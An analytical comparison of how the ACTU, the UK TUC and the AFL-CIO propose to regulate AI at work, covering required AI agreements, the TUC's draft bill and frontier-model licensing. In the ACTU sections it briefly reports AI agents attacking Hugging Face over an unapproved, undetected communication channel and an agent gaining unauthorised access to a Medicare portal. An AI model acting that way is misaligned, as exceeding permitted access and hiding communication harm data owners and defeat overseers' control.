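# The Australian Council of Trade Unions' AI campaign compared with the UK TUC, the US AFL-CIO and global union bodies

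## The ACTU's campaign: workplace agreements on AI and a national regulator

A peak union body is a national federation of unions that speaks for them to government but usually does not bargain with individual employers. Australia has the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), Britain has the Trades Union Congress (TUC), and the United States has the American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations (AFL-CIO). All three belong to the International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC), the worldwide organisation of such federations, and to the Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC), which represents unions at the OECD, a policy body of mostly wealthy countries. All five union organisations have set out how they think governments should regulate artificial intelligence and how employers should introduce it in workplaces.

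These bodies all want workers to have a "voice", which can mean very different powers. Consultation requires an employer to inform workers and hear their views before acting, but the employer still decides. Collective bargaining is negotiation between a union and an employer over terms that bind both once agreed, and it can end with no deal. A required agreement is stronger than either, because the employer must settle terms with its workforce before it may go ahead. The ACTU asked for this in 2025, under the name AI Implementation Agreement. In 2026 it added a demand aimed at the developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

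### The workplace demand

The policy behind the campaign dates from the June 2024 ACTU Congress, the Australian union movement's main decision-making body, which meets every three years. More than 1,000 delegates attended, according to the IEU's *ACTU Congress celebrates wins, galvanises unions for fights ahead* (2024). They endorsed the ACTU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which calls for a National AI Authority and for binding law in place of voluntary codes. Under the policy, employers would have to consult workers before making final decisions about new technology, contractors would get the same rights as employees, and unions could bargain over any actual or potential use of AI.

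On 29 July 2025, three weeks before a government roundtable on economic reform, the ACTU made a more concrete demand in *Unions seek enforceable agreements on the use of AI* (2025). Before introducing a new AI technology, an employer would have to consult its staff and reach an AI Implementation Agreement with them. The agreement would have to include guarantees on job security, skills and retraining, transparency about how the employer uses the technology, and privacy, including what data the employer collects and how it uses them. To support the agreements, the ACTU wanted a national Artificial Intelligence Act and an adequately funded National AI Authority.

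Joseph Mitchell, the ACTU's assistant secretary, said companies without an agreement should lose their eligibility for government contracts and for public funding such as research and development incentives. That would hurt a defence contractor badly but have little effect on a restaurant chain. In that announcement, the ACTU did not propose a fine or exempt small businesses. More importantly, it did not say who would settle the terms if talks failed.

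Australian law already makes employers consult. Under the Fair Work Act, the main federal employment statute, the duty begins once an employer has made a "definite decision" to introduce a major change that is likely to have a significant effect on employees. The rule comes from a 1984 test case before the federal industrial tribunal of the day. The ACTU argued in that case that consultation should start before the decision, and lost. (The Minerals Council of Australia, which speaks for mining companies, tells this story in a hostile briefing, the MCA's *Proposals to use Artificial Intelligence as a pretext to expand union control* (2025). Its point is that the unions have wanted this for forty years and AI is the latest excuse.)

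Employers must also consult over changes to rosters or hours and over dismissals of 15 or more employees for economic or technological reasons (Australian Government, 2026). Safety law separately requires them to consult about risks to health. Unions and employers can agree to further duties in enterprise bargaining.

An AI Implementation Agreement would require employers to consult before deciding to introduce AI and, more importantly, to reach an agreement that includes guarantees about jobs. At present, an employer can consult and then proceed as planned. The ACTU's proposal would also apply to more changes. Its July 2025 demand covers "new AI technologies" without testing whether the change is major, so a scheduling tool that only slightly alters shifts could well be covered by the new duty but not the present one. As the MCA notes, the ACTU had argued in an October 2024 submission that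 any AI affecting people's work is inherently high risk. The TUC's 2024 draft bill requires risk assessments for a narrower class of high-risk decisions.

The ACTU has also asked for a right to refuse AI, though a narrower one than the headlines suggested. *ACTU Advocates for Workers' Right to Refuse AI Use* (Marin-Guzman, 2025) reported in June 2025 that unions wanted workers to be able to refuse AI that is not in the public interest. The wording that Congress endorsed concerns workers in fields where AI would be "inappropriate or carry undue risk", and its one example is medical decision-making. A later, looser clause would remove any barrier to workers "determining how they will interact and work with technology", which a union official could interpret very broadly. The July 2025 announcement does not mention a right to refuse.

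The 2024 policy relies heavily on bargaining to share the gains from AI. Unions would seek "AI productivity clauses" so that pay rises as output does, and so that new tools do not simply mean harder work or fewer jobs. Where job losses are unavoidable, the policy calls for retraining, compensation and help to find other work.

### Would it be a veto?

Employers objected at once. Innes Willox, who runs the Australian Industry Group, one of the country's largest employer associations, argued in its *ACTU demand for union-led AI regulatory regime would stifle innovation* that the plan would let unions decide whether and how industry adopts AI. He particularly disliked the use of public contracts to put pressure on employers. He accepted that involving workers is sometimes useful, but thought that in other cases it is neither feasible nor desirable, and that employers should judge when to do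 it.

The MCA said unions would gain "effective veto powers". It argued that employers would have to consult about even potential uses of AI. In its view, a union that disliked any project, or thought the consultation inadequate, could take the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, which could then decide whether the project goes ahead.

In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, warned that new regulation could stifle the adoption of AI, and it preferred to fix gaps in existing laws. An alliance of nearly 30 industry groups backed that approach, according to techpartner.news' *Productivity Commission calls for less regulation to drive AI adoption*. The Commission is concerned about the economic cost of delay, and estimates that AI will add at least 2.3% to productivity over a decade, or about $116 billion in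 GDP. The Australian Government repeats this figure but warns that it is highly uncertain.

The ACTU replied in *PC Report proposes to sell out Australian workers and their industries* (2025) that the Commission had ignored research showing that AI works best when employers consult workers and design its use with them. This claim has some support in OECD case studies, cited by the Australian Government, in which firms often credited consultation for the success of an AI project. The case studies are evidence for consulting early and well, but they do not show that a compulsory signed agreement achieves anything that good consultation would not.

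Whether employers are right to call the proposal a veto depends on what happens in a deadlock. If the law barred employers from introducing an AI system without an agreement, and nobody could impose one, workers could block any system by refusing to sign, and the employers would be right. If the only penalty were the one Mitchell named, a company could go ahead without an agreement and give up its government contracts. That would cost some firms a lot and others almost nothing, depending on how much government work they do.

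The 2024 Congress policy also asks for clear and unequivocal arbitration powers over disputes about AI at work, which would leave the final decision to the tribunal. The MCA's own account also ends with the Fair Work Commission deciding. This would not give unions a veto, but it would still seriously limit management, and delay alone can end a project.

The ACTU has not been very consistent about whether employers should have to consult or to reach agreements. Its July 2025 announcement includes both requirements. Five weeks later, its *Unions seizing the opportunities of AI and protecting the fair go* (2025) led with a duty to consult but still listed the guarantees that "AI agreements" would contain.

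Sally McManus, then ACTU secretary, answered the charge that unions wanted a veto in July 2026. In the ACTU's *Unions welcome PM's AI intervention* (2026), she said that unions did not want to veto the use of technology, "only to veto the harm it could cause". That leaves open who decides what counts as harm. If job losses count, as the ACTU plainly thinks they do, a power to veto harm would cover much of what some employers buy AI for.

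Ministers have supported union involvement in decisions about workplace AI, but not a union veto. Andrew Leigh, an assistant minister, said in Treasury's *Fair work in the age of AI* (2025) that consultation and collective bargaining must cover technological change and algorithmic management, the use of software to recruit, schedule, monitor, assess, pay or dismiss workers. He did not endorse required agreements. *Canberra Rules Out Workplace AI Union Veto* (Marin-Guzman, 2026) reported that the workplace relations minister, Amanda Rishworth, went further in April 2026 and ruled out a veto. HR Leader quotes her saying that cooperation between government, unions and employers "does not, and should not, involve a right of veto".

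Rishworth offered the ACTU a place on the AI Employment and Workplaces Forum. According to HCAMag's *Government moves to rein in workplace AI*, the forum brings the ACTU secretary together with the heads of the main business groups at least three times a year to discuss how firms adopt AI, how workers share in the gains and whether current laws are adequate. The *AI Employment and Workplaces Forum* entry in the Australian Government's directory classes it as a non-statutory advisory body, so it cannot bind anyone.

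### From employers to developers

In September 2026 Melissa Donnelly, McManus's successor at the ACTU, called for a licensing regime under which an AI model could be sold in Australia only while its developer met set safety conditions. Donnelly (2026), in *AI tech pioneers' fears of AI beyond human control*, listed the conditions: regular safety audits, guardrails against high-risk uses, effective governance and mandatory reports of major incidents. Companies that failed to comply would face stiff penalties and, ultimately, a ban from the Australian market. She wanted the AI Safety Institute, which the government created in 2026 to test and monitor AI, to run the scheme, but said the institute would need greater powers.

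Her case doesn't depend on the worst scenarios. She pointed out that the heads of rival AI companies were saying the technology was advancing too quickly, and that researchers had resigned over it. She then turned to harms that had already happened, such as AI-made child abuse material and cyberattacks. Her main example was an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and ran undetected for days over an unapproved communication channel. She argued that a company that can miss this should not be the only one checking its own work.

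The change of subject had a precedent in the 2024 Congress policy, which noted that work on alignment, or getting AI to pursue human objectives, was falling behind the technology. The policy also called for developers to share legal liability for some harms. The licence still differs from the workplace agreement because it would bind developers as well as the firms that deploy their models, and a public regulator would enforce it. Donnelly gave workers no formal role in running it.

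She also left unclear whether restrictions would apply before or only after a model causes harm. She would ban models that "cause harm by operating unsafely", which means acting after the damage, but she also wrote that developers who have not reduced the risks should not be allowed to profit from Australians in the first place, which is normally enforced through licensing.

Two weeks later the ACTU published the *Joint Statement on Sovereign AI Capability in Australia* with three groups of AI researchers: the UNSW AI Institute, the Australian Institute for Machine Learning at Adelaide University, and the Kingston AI Group. The statement asks the government to coordinate and invest in AI that Australians develop themselves. It defines sovereign capability as being able to build, adapt, evaluate and run AI systems on computing and data infrastructure that Australians own or control, even if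 foreign companies cut off access. Having data centres on Australian soil is not enough to meet this definition. The signatories also want the economic value to stay in the country, working people to get a fair share of it, and priority to go to AI that augments work.

This is more industrial policy than safety policy, but it fits with the licence because a threat to ban a foreign model is more believable when there is a local alternative. The ACTU also deals with the foreign firms and has an agreement with Microsoft.

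### What the ACTU has won, and what it has not

The federal government has not adopted the ACTU's proposal to require workplace agreements on AI. Its fullest statement on workplace AI is its March 2026 response to a parliamentary inquiry. The inquiry had recommended stronger duties to consult before, during and after the introduction of new technology, which is well short of requiring an agreement, but the government did not commit even to that. It described the existing duties, called the present laws flexible enough to accommodate new technologies, and promised further analysis of whether they remain effective. For its own staff, it is working with public service unions on guidance about consultation over AI. Its main AI announcements since March have not added a required agreement either. In a July 2026 list of AI safety priorities, the Attorney-General's Department left workplace safety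 to the tripartite forum.

The National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 therefore gave the ACTU favourable wording but little concrete change. The ACTU's *AI Plan puts workers at the centre* (2025) welcomed its commitments to meaningful consultation, training and workplace laws that are "fit for purpose". The MCA was alarmed by the same commitments and thought it highly likely that the government would move to amend the Fair Work Act during 2026. So far, both sides seem to have overestimated what the commitments would lead to. The plan also did not lead to the National AI Act that the ACTU had asked for. The government had floated an AI-specific law in 2024, with ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses, according to iTnews' *Union calls for 'mandatory' employee consultations on AI programs*, but by March 2026 it was describing its approach as building on existing law.

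Safety law may be an easier route. New South Wales introduced a bill in November 2025 that would make employers responsible for risks from "digital work systems", including excessive workloads and unreasonable surveillance, and would let union officials inspect those systems. In October 2026, a national review of the model safety laws recommended stronger consultation rights and a national AI strategy, according to the ACTU's *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026). These recommendations to ministers are not yet binding.

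Creative workers have done rather better. Under the ACTU's 2024 Congress policy, developers should obtain consent and pay before training models on people's work, and any copyright exception for text and data mining (copying works in bulk so that software can analyse them) should be tightly limited. When the Productivity Commission discussed such an exception at length in 2025, the ACTU accused it of opening the door to theft from artists and Indigenous communities. The Australian Government has since said it is not considering one. In July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, went further and promised that no company could build or train AI models on Australian creative works without the creator's consent, as Gadens' *Prime Minister announces national AI regulation* reports. The government is still consulting on how creators would give consent and what developers would pay.

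That promise came with a larger plan to legislate Australian Standards for AI, which a new Office of AI in the prime minister's department would draft. Operators of large data centres would have to underwrite new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid, supply the grid with at least as much energy as they draw from it, and pay for any extra water infrastructure. The ACTU had wanted the government to make its existing expectations of data centres mandatory, and McManus called this step towards that a win. The plan was not yet law in October, when International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026) reported that the government had only begun consultations, which by then also covered the safety of frontier models.

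The biggest gain came on 10 November 2026, when Albanese announced a dedicated AI safety regulator and six duties for frontier developers that want to operate in Australia. The ACTU can take only part of the credit, because Albanese was responding to a breach in June, when an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government portal for health insurance data. The government also plans "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* lists among the measures risk assessments, security controls during development and deployment, third-party evaluation of models, incident reports, and continuing disclosure of each company's safety framework.

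This looks much like Donnelly's licence. Outside evaluation serves much the same purpose as her audits, and both plans include incident reports and penalties. But the early accounts do not mention a licence that the regulator could withdraw, and the regulator would be a new body rather than an enlarged AI Safety Institute. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) and White both present the plan as a response to the breach. In *Unions strongly welcome PM's AI safety regulator and regulation*, the ACTU correctly pointed out that unions had been asking for binding rules since 2024. Probably the breach determined the timing, and the unions had helped to make the idea respectable.

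The government had not introduced the bill by late November. On the day of the announcement, EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) noted that there was no date for it. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, expected legislation in early 2027, although the title implies that the duties are already in force. The bill's content could still change. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026), a rapid review of the breach made 18 recommendations, including a duty to report misaligned behaviour by AI systems and possible criminal liability for companies that fail to prevent harm.

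On the day Albanese announced the regulator, Qantas said it would cut and outsource 850 jobs as it made more use of AI. The ACTU raised this in its statement welcoming the regulator. The six duties apply to companies that develop frontier models, so they would not require an airline to consult anyone.

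## The TUC's draft AI bill of 2024 and what the TUC asks for now

In April 2024 the TUC published a complete draft law, Allen and Masters' *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill* (2024), with 52 sections, four schedules and explanatory notes. The bill would give workers a weaker say than the ACTU wants, because it requires consultation but not agreement. But it specifies who must do what, by when, and who can take the employer to a tribunal, whereas the ACTU later announced its AI Implementation Agreements with important details still missing.

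### Who wrote it and why

The drafters, Robin Allen KC and Dee Masters, are employment lawyers at the barristers' chambers Cloisters. In 2021 they wrote a report for the TUC on gaps in the law. In September 2023 the TUC formed a taskforce with them and the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge University. An advisory committee met three times and commented on each draft, according to the TUC's *The AI Bill project*. Its members included research bodies such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, several unions, the technology trade association techUK, the CIPD (the professional body for human resources managers) and MPs from more than one party. Members did not have to endorse the draft bill, and the policy is the TUC's alone.

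When the TUC published its draft AI bill in 2024, the Conservative government had five principles for AI, which it left existing regulators to apply, and no plan to legislate. The TUC had listed its own values in a 2021 manifesto. Adam Cantwell Corn of Connected by Data, a campaign group that advised on the bill, said in Computer Weekly's *TUC publishes legislative proposal to protect workers from AI* that the debate needed to "get beyond woolly ideas". The TUC called its bill "ready to go" and thought Parliament could pass it quickly. An election was coming, and the Morning Star reported that Labour's shadow employment minister was due to speak at the launch, so the TUC was probably writing for the next government.

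The draft bill was not quite "ready to go". The caps on compensation still read "£xx", and the clause on complaints about a failure to consult cites the wrong section numbers. A government lawyer could easily fix both.

In May 2023 Mick Whitley, a Labour backbencher, introduced a bill in the Commons with four measures that reappear in the TUC's draft: a duty to consult workers and unions before introducing AI, human review of high-risk decisions, a reversed burden of proof in discrimination cases and a right to disconnect. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Workers’ Rights)* (2023) records that Whitley told MPs he had drawn on the TUC's manifesto, and the TUC credits his bill with inspiring its own. Whitley's bill fell that October, when the parliamentary session ended before its second reading.

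### What counts as high-risk

Most of the duties apply only to high-risk decision-making. Section 5 covers any decision an employer makes about employees, other workers or jobseekers if an AI system takes or supports it. A decision is therefore still covered if a manager signs off the system's recommendation. Under section 6, the decision is high-risk if it could produce "legal effects" for the person or "other similarly significant effects".

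That is vague, so Schedule 2 lists activities that tribunals would presume to be high-risk unless the employer proved otherwise. The list seems to cover most of what a personnel department does, including recruitment, pay, working hours, performance assessment, discipline, dismissal, references and tracking people's movements.

The test still has an important limit, which the explanatory notes illustrate. It covers a supermarket that uses AI to set shifts based on footfall and the weather, even if the software uses no data about individual staff. But it does not cover a factory that uses AI to decide how many bottles to make, as long as shift times stay the same, because nobody is making a decision about workers. By the same logic, a company could buy a chatbot to do its copywriters' work and have no duties to them under most of the bill, unless it also used AI to choose whom to dismiss.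 The ACTU's demand would apply in both cases.

### Before an employer can use the system

Under section 14, an employer must complete a Workplace AI Risk Assessment before any high-risk use begins. The assessment must describe the system's purpose, its logic, the data it will process and how the employer will check its accuracy. It must also assess the risks to workers' rights under safety, equality, human rights and data protection law, and list measures to remove them. The employer must repeat the assessment at least every 12 months and add how often the system was wrong, how its decisions affected groups such as women or disabled people, how often staff changed those decisions, and whether the system caused harm. In one example from the notes, a manager checks 10% of a warehouse system's safety alerts against CCTV to find the rate of false alarms.

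There is no pass mark. An employer that finds a serious risk has to plan measures "with a view to eliminating" it, but nothing in section 14 stops it from going ahead if they fail. (Other laws, such as the Equality Act, might.)

The employer would also have to consult both workers and their representatives. Section 15 would require it to share the assessment with affected workers, listen to their concerns and discuss how to remove or change the bad parts, at least a month before the system makes or supports any high-risk decision. Section 39 would require it to consult the recognised union, or other elected representatives where there is none, on the same timetable. Both consultations would be repeated every year. Section 39 would protect only employees, so gig workers who count as "workers" but not employees could rely only on section 15.

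The draft bill would require employers to consult representatives "with a view to reaching agreement", wording the drafters took from British law on collective redundancies. This is stronger than a duty to listen, because a tribunal could presumably ask whether the employer had really tried to agree. But after a month of honest talks, the employer could still start using the system over the union's objections.

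Section 16 would also require employers to keep a register of the systems they use, open to workers and jobseekers. It would list each system's purpose, the kinds of decision it contributes to and the type of data it processes. Employers would have three months from a system's first use to register it, so people would often be able to look it up only after it had been used in decisions about them.

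### Once the system is running

If a high-risk decision harms someone, or might be expected to, that person could ask for a written explanation of how it affects them personally (section 17) and for a human to reconsider it (section 18). The employer would normally have 28 days to respond to either request. The reviewer would need suitable training and the power to change the decision. The notes describe an employee who receives a final written warning because the absence software failed to process her doctor's note, a mistake that a human reviewer should catch.

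Under both rights, however, an employer can refuse to provide an explanation if doing so is not "reasonably practicable". This may make it easier to refuse when a system is harder to understand. According to the notes, a man who wants to know why he never sees adverts for nursing jobs would not get an explanation, because the recruitment tool has analysed more than a million users.

Section 21 would ban emotion recognition in high-risk decisions that could harm a worker or jobseeker. Emotion recognition software infers people's attention, feelings or intentions from biometric data such as facial images. Harmless uses would remain legal, although Computer Weekly described the ban as complete.

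The bill's boldest rules concern discrimination. Under section 29, if someone claimed that an employer had discriminated by relying on AI, the employer would have to prove that neither the system nor the people using it had discriminated. This is meant to stop claimants from losing simply because nobody can see inside the software. In return, employers would get a new defence if they had not built or modified the system, had audited it for discrimination before use and had monitored how staff used it.

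That defence could leave some victims with very little redress. In one example from the notes, a woman says that a team-building tool keeps putting her on inferior projects because of her sex. Her employer cannot explain the tool's choices but wins because it audited the tool. The bill leaves room for a claim against the supplier but does not create one.

Section 33 would make a dismissal automatically unfair if the main reason for it was "unfair reliance" on high-risk decision-making. Employees would have this protection from their first day, whereas most protection against unfair dismissal then began after two years. Section 38 would give unions the data about their members that an employer uses, or plans to use, for AI decisions. The employer would have to anonymise the data unless members agreed otherwise, and could leave out anyone who objected. A union could then check for itself whether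 a bonus algorithm was paying women less, for example.

Section 31 stops employers from requiring employees to work or answer messages outside agreed hours, except in an emergency or where a collective or workforce agreement allows it.

| Duty | Who can complain | What a tribunal can order |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment, direct consultation, register, explanation and reconsideration (sections 14–18) | An affected worker, employee or jobseeker | Declaration, capped compensation, recommendations |
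| No harmful emotion recognition (section 21) | An affected worker, employee or jobseeker | Declaration, capped compensation, recommendations |
| No discrimination through AI (sections 24–30) | Anyone with an Equality Act claim about work | Equality Act remedies, including recommendations about the system |
| No dismissal through unfair reliance on AI (section 33) | The dismissed employee | Unfair dismissal remedies, interim relief, recommendations |
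| Data for unions (section 38) | The union | Recommendations, then compensation if the employer culpably fails to comply |
| Consultation with representatives (section 39) | The union, other representatives or, in some cases, affected employees | Declaration, capped compensation for employees |
| Right to disconnect (section 31) | The employee | Declaration, up to a day's pay for each day of breach |

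Almost all of this depends on somebody bringing a case. Regulators could demand to see assessments and registers, and an employer that ignored such a demand without good reason would face a fine, but regulators could not fine it for a bad assessment. Claimants would run little risk of paying the other side's costs because, as Allen and Masters point out, tribunals ordinarily leave each party to pay its own. A tribunal could also recommend that an employer stop using a system the employer cannot explain, and award more compensation if the employer was at fault for not complying.

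### What came from the EU, and what is missing

The TUC compares its approach to the EU's AI Act, which puts heavier duties on riskier uses. *Is the UK’s “pro-innovation” approach to AI regulation sustainable?*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, calls the TUC's version simpler because it deals only with high-risk and prohibited uses. *Employment Legal Update featured in the Global Gambling Monthly Roundup*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, finds that the TUC's definitions of high-risk decisions closely mirror the AI Act's.

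The bill's wording draws on several sources. The explanatory notes compare the high-risk test to Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the version of the EU's data protection law that Britain kept after Brexit. The register follows the EU's directive on platform workers. The text on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials where some rules do not apply, comes from the EU's AI Act. The definition of AI is the OECD's, which the EU had also adopted. The bill therefore borrows from European law, but its main collective right, consultation under section 39, is British.

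The bill places no safety duties on the developers of frontier models. Developers appear in it as part of the "value chain" that an employer must describe, and as possible defendants in discrimination claims. An employer could comply with every section while using a model that nobody had tested for dangerous capabilities. The bill also does little to share the gains from AI, apart from giving unions access to data.

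### What lawyers and employers objected to

CMS thought the definition of high-risk was broad and warned of a "substantial (and human) administrative burden". It also thought the right to disconnect was slightly out of place. The TUC answers that the right guards against AI intensifying work, and CMS itself noted that workers had complained to the TUC about technology monitoring their time. But CMS has a point, because section 31 would apply even to an employer that used no AI.

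The drafters respond to concerns about the burden on employers by saying that many already carry out other kinds of risk assessment. Ministers could also exempt firms with fewer than ten employees from most of the individual duties. The exemption would not help a large company with dozens of systems, each needing a yearly assessment and two rounds of consultation. Whether that is too much depends on how much harm the systems do, which the assessments are partly meant to establish.

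Linklaters, also a law firm, noted that the penalties are light by European standards. A company that breaks the EU's ban on emotion recognition at work risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the TUC's bill, it would owe whatever compensation a tribunal thought fair, up to a cap.

Employers' organisations have been more concerned with the government's Employment Rights Bill than with the TUC's AI bill. techUK urged ministers to rethink parts of the Employment Rights Bill, and CIPD's *Tracking UK law changes under the Employment Rights Act 2025* reports that the CIPD joined six other business groups in complaining about the union provisions. Both organisations had sat on the advisory committee for the TUC's AI bill, but that clearly didn't make them allies of the TUC on union rights in general.

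### What the polls measured

The TUC published the bill alongside a YouGov poll. YouGov surveyed 2,324 adults online on 4 and 5 April 2024 and put the questions to the 1,451 who were in work. Of these, 69% agreed that employers "should have to consult their staff first" before bringing in new technologies such as AI. Most opposed using AI to decide on performance and bonuses (71%), hiring (77%) and firing (86%). Most respondents were stricter on firing than the TUC, whose bill would let employers use AI to help choose whom to dismiss as long as they followed the rules.

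In a second poll, in July 2025, Survation surveyed 2,605 adults from an online panel. The TUC reported that 51% were concerned about the impact of AI and new technologies on their job, rising to 62% of workers aged 25 to 34. Exactly half, which the press release calls a majority, thought workers and unions should have an equal say with business over the future of AI and technology in the UK, and 17% disagreed. The results are good evidence that people want a say, but "an equal say" could mean many different things in law.

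### From a bill to a wider strategy

When the second poll came out in August 2025, Labour had been in power for a year without introducing an AI bill. The poll accompanied the TUC's *Building a Pro-Worker AI Innovation Strategy* (2025), which still asks for a law enacting the 2024 provisions but puts them among many other demands.

The most important addition is collective bargaining. The TUC wants the legal framework for union recognition to cover the introduction of new technologies, including AI, and wants bargaining across whole sectors. This would give workers a stronger say than section 39. The TUC also wants elected worker directors to make up a third of the board at companies with more than 250 staff. It sees bargaining as a key way for workers to get their share of any productivity gains, and higher taxes on wealth and capital gains as a way to spread the rest.

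Private technology suppliers receive about £14 billion a year from the public sector, and the TUC wants every public contract to require union access and recognition, decent terms and training. These conditions resemble the ACTU's plan to withhold contracts from companies without an AI agreement, but they concern employment standards in general. The TUC had already published a report on linking procurement to such standards in 2022, so it did not need to borrow the idea from Australia. On research policy, it did look abroad, citing the AFL-CIO's partnership with the US National Science Foundation as a model.

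The strategy's best example of why staff should be involved comes from the Legal Aid Agency, which automated the assessment of barristers' fee claims in 2016 without consulting its case workers. The system got 19% of claims wrong, compared with 3% for the case workers, and a union representative was central to spotting the problem. This is only one case, and consultation might not have caught the errors in advance, but the case workers were well placed to notice them.

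In 2026 the TUC repeated most of this to the Commons Business and Trade Committee. In its submission, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, the TUC asks for the bill's provisions, statutory bargaining over AI and worker directors. It cites a King's College London study in which firms highly exposed to AI cut employment by 4.5% on average, almost entirely in junior jobs, while average pay rose by more than £1,300. That supports the TUC's worry about who gains from AI. Its claim that the promised productivity gains have yet to appear is weaker, since it relies partly on a trial in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI. The trial used tools from early 2025, which were well out of date by 2026.

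The TUC has moved very little on frontier AI. In its 2025 strategy, it asks for workers and unions to inform the AI Security Institute's research on jobs and economic disruption, though it uses the institute's old name, the AI Safety Institute. It notes that the institute has no regulatory powers but does not ask for it to be given any. Neither the strategy nor the 2024 draft bill proposes anything like the ACTU's licensing regime.

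### What has come of it

Parliament has not passed the TUC's bill. The TUC's *General Council Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Labour's manifesto commitment to an AI bill "has not materialised". The TUC does claim some progress: the government has dropped its plan to weaken copyright protections, taken up "pro-worker AI" as a theme, and given unions places on several advisory bodies.

Peers tried to get part of the idea into law through the Employment Rights Bill. The Institute for the Future of Work's *Employment Rights Bill Probing Amendments* (2025) describes an amendment that Lord Clement-Jones tabled in June 2025, which would have made employers assess the risks and impact of workplace AI. Probing amendments are mainly a way to make ministers explain their position, and in 2026 the TUC was still asking for the assessments. A speaker in the Lords cited the TUC's bill by name in July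 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Employment Rights Bill* (2025).

The resulting Employment Rights Act 2025 helps the TUC indirectly. It strengthens collective bargaining rights and gives unions a right of access to workplaces. Ministers expected to bring the right of access into force in October 2026, according to the UK government's *Make Work Pay trade union right of access*. If unions gained members and more of them were recognised, more employers would have to negotiate, whether or not the law mentions AI.

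Workplace surveillance, which the government is handling separately from the Act, is the issue on which it has come closest to the TUC's position. According to the UK government's *Workplace monitoring technologies consultation*, its Make Work Pay plan promised consultation and negotiation "with a view to agreement" before employers introduce surveillance technologies, which is almost the same wording as section 39. The government consulted on this from 8 July to 30 September 2026. *UK government consults workplace monitoring technologies* (Margolis and Drury, 2026) lists the three options it offered: a statutory code of practice with guidance, a legal duty to consult and negotiate, or guidance alone.

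The legal duty would help the TUC a lot. Employment tribunals would enforce it, and employers that failed to consult could have to pay protective awards to staff, according to Global Workplace Insider's *Government consultation on new workplace monitoring technologies rules* (2026). BDBF's *Government launches consultation on regulating workplace monitoring technologies* (2026) explains that the consultation defines monitoring broadly, including digital tools that make decisions using data about workers. The duty would therefore cover much of algorithmic management. It would not by itself give anyone a personalised explanation or reverse the burden of proof, and guidance alone would not change the law.

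The TUC and the Communication Workers Union (CWU) both responded to the consultation. The CWU argued that monitoring damages trust and health, and costs employers money through sickness and staff turnover (CWU Eastern No5 Branch, *CWU response to government consultation on workplace monitoring technologies*, 2026). On 3 December 2026 the government was still considering what to do (Hodge, *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools*, 2026).

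## The AFL-CIO: bargaining rights, state laws and principles for AI at work

The AFL-CIO represents 63 unions and nearly 15 million workers. Its main AI documents set out principles rather than a draft law like the TUC's, and they do not include the ACTU's demand for a signed agreement before each new system. The AFL-CIO mostly wants more workers to have ordinary bargaining rights, and wants state laws to stop particular abuses. By December 2026 it had made the most progress in the states.

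### Who can bargain over AI

American unions mostly bargain with one employer at a time, often over a single workplace, so a good AI clause at one hospital doesn't cover nurses at another. About nine in ten American workers do not belong to a union. Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, points out that AI is arriving when union membership is at a historic low and support for the unemployed is unusually limited.

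The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 requires a private employer whose workers have chosen a union to bargain in good faith over pay, hours and other terms and conditions of employment. A union therefore has a good claim to bargain over software that monitors or disciplines its members, but a weaker claim to bargain over a decision to reorganise the business around AI. In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a company had to bargain over the effects on staff of closing part of its business for economic reasons, but not over the decision to close it. By the same reasoning, a union might get to negotiate severance and retraining but not the AI project itself.

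In the United States, even an employer that must bargain can usually impose its final offer once talks reach a genuine deadlock, so it generally gets its way unless the workers can strike effectively. The ACTU has not said clearly what should happen in a deadlock.

### The eight principles

On 15 October 2025, the AFL-CIO launched its Workers First Initiative on AI with a four-page document, *Artificial Intelligence: Principles to Protect Workers* (2025). Most of the document's eight principles contain at least one fairly concrete rule.

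| Principle | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Labour rights and bargaining | Employers negotiate over new technology and do not use AI to obstruct organising. Workers who lose jobs get advance notice, income support and retraining. |
| Guardrails against harmful uses | Workers know what data employers collect and must opt in. A human reviews automated decisions, and workers can appeal on scheduling, discipline, pay, hiring and firing. |
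| Copyright | Developers do not train AI on creative work without explicit consent and payment. |
| Training | AI training programmes use apprenticeships and joint union-employer schemes. |
| Worker voice in research | Publicly funded AI research includes workers and unions. |
| Transparency and accountability | Workers get understandable explanations and can override AI using their professional judgement. Companies that cause harm face significant financial penalties. |
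| Government procurement | Public agencies negotiate with staff and unions before adopting AI that affects work or services. |
| Civil rights and democracy | The law bars algorithms that exclude people because of race, gender, age or disability, and punishes uses that undermine democracy. |

The AFL-CIO goes further on data than the TUC's bill, which requires employers to disclose and assess their systems but not to get each worker's consent. But an opt-in may protect workers less than it appears to, because someone who needs the job will often agree to whatever the employer asks. The right to override AI resembles the ACTU's right to refuse it, and both organisations have safety-critical work such as medicine in mind.

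The AFL-CIO's rule on displacement is weaker than the ACTU's because it would help people who lose their jobs, whereas the ACTU's AI Implementation Agreements would have to include guarantees on job security. The AFL-CIO comes closest to the Australian demand in the public sector, where it says no agency should introduce a tool affecting work or services without first "negotiating and collaborating" with the workforce, but it does not explicitly require the two sides to agree. The principles also do not specify which regulator would enforce them or how large the penalties would be.

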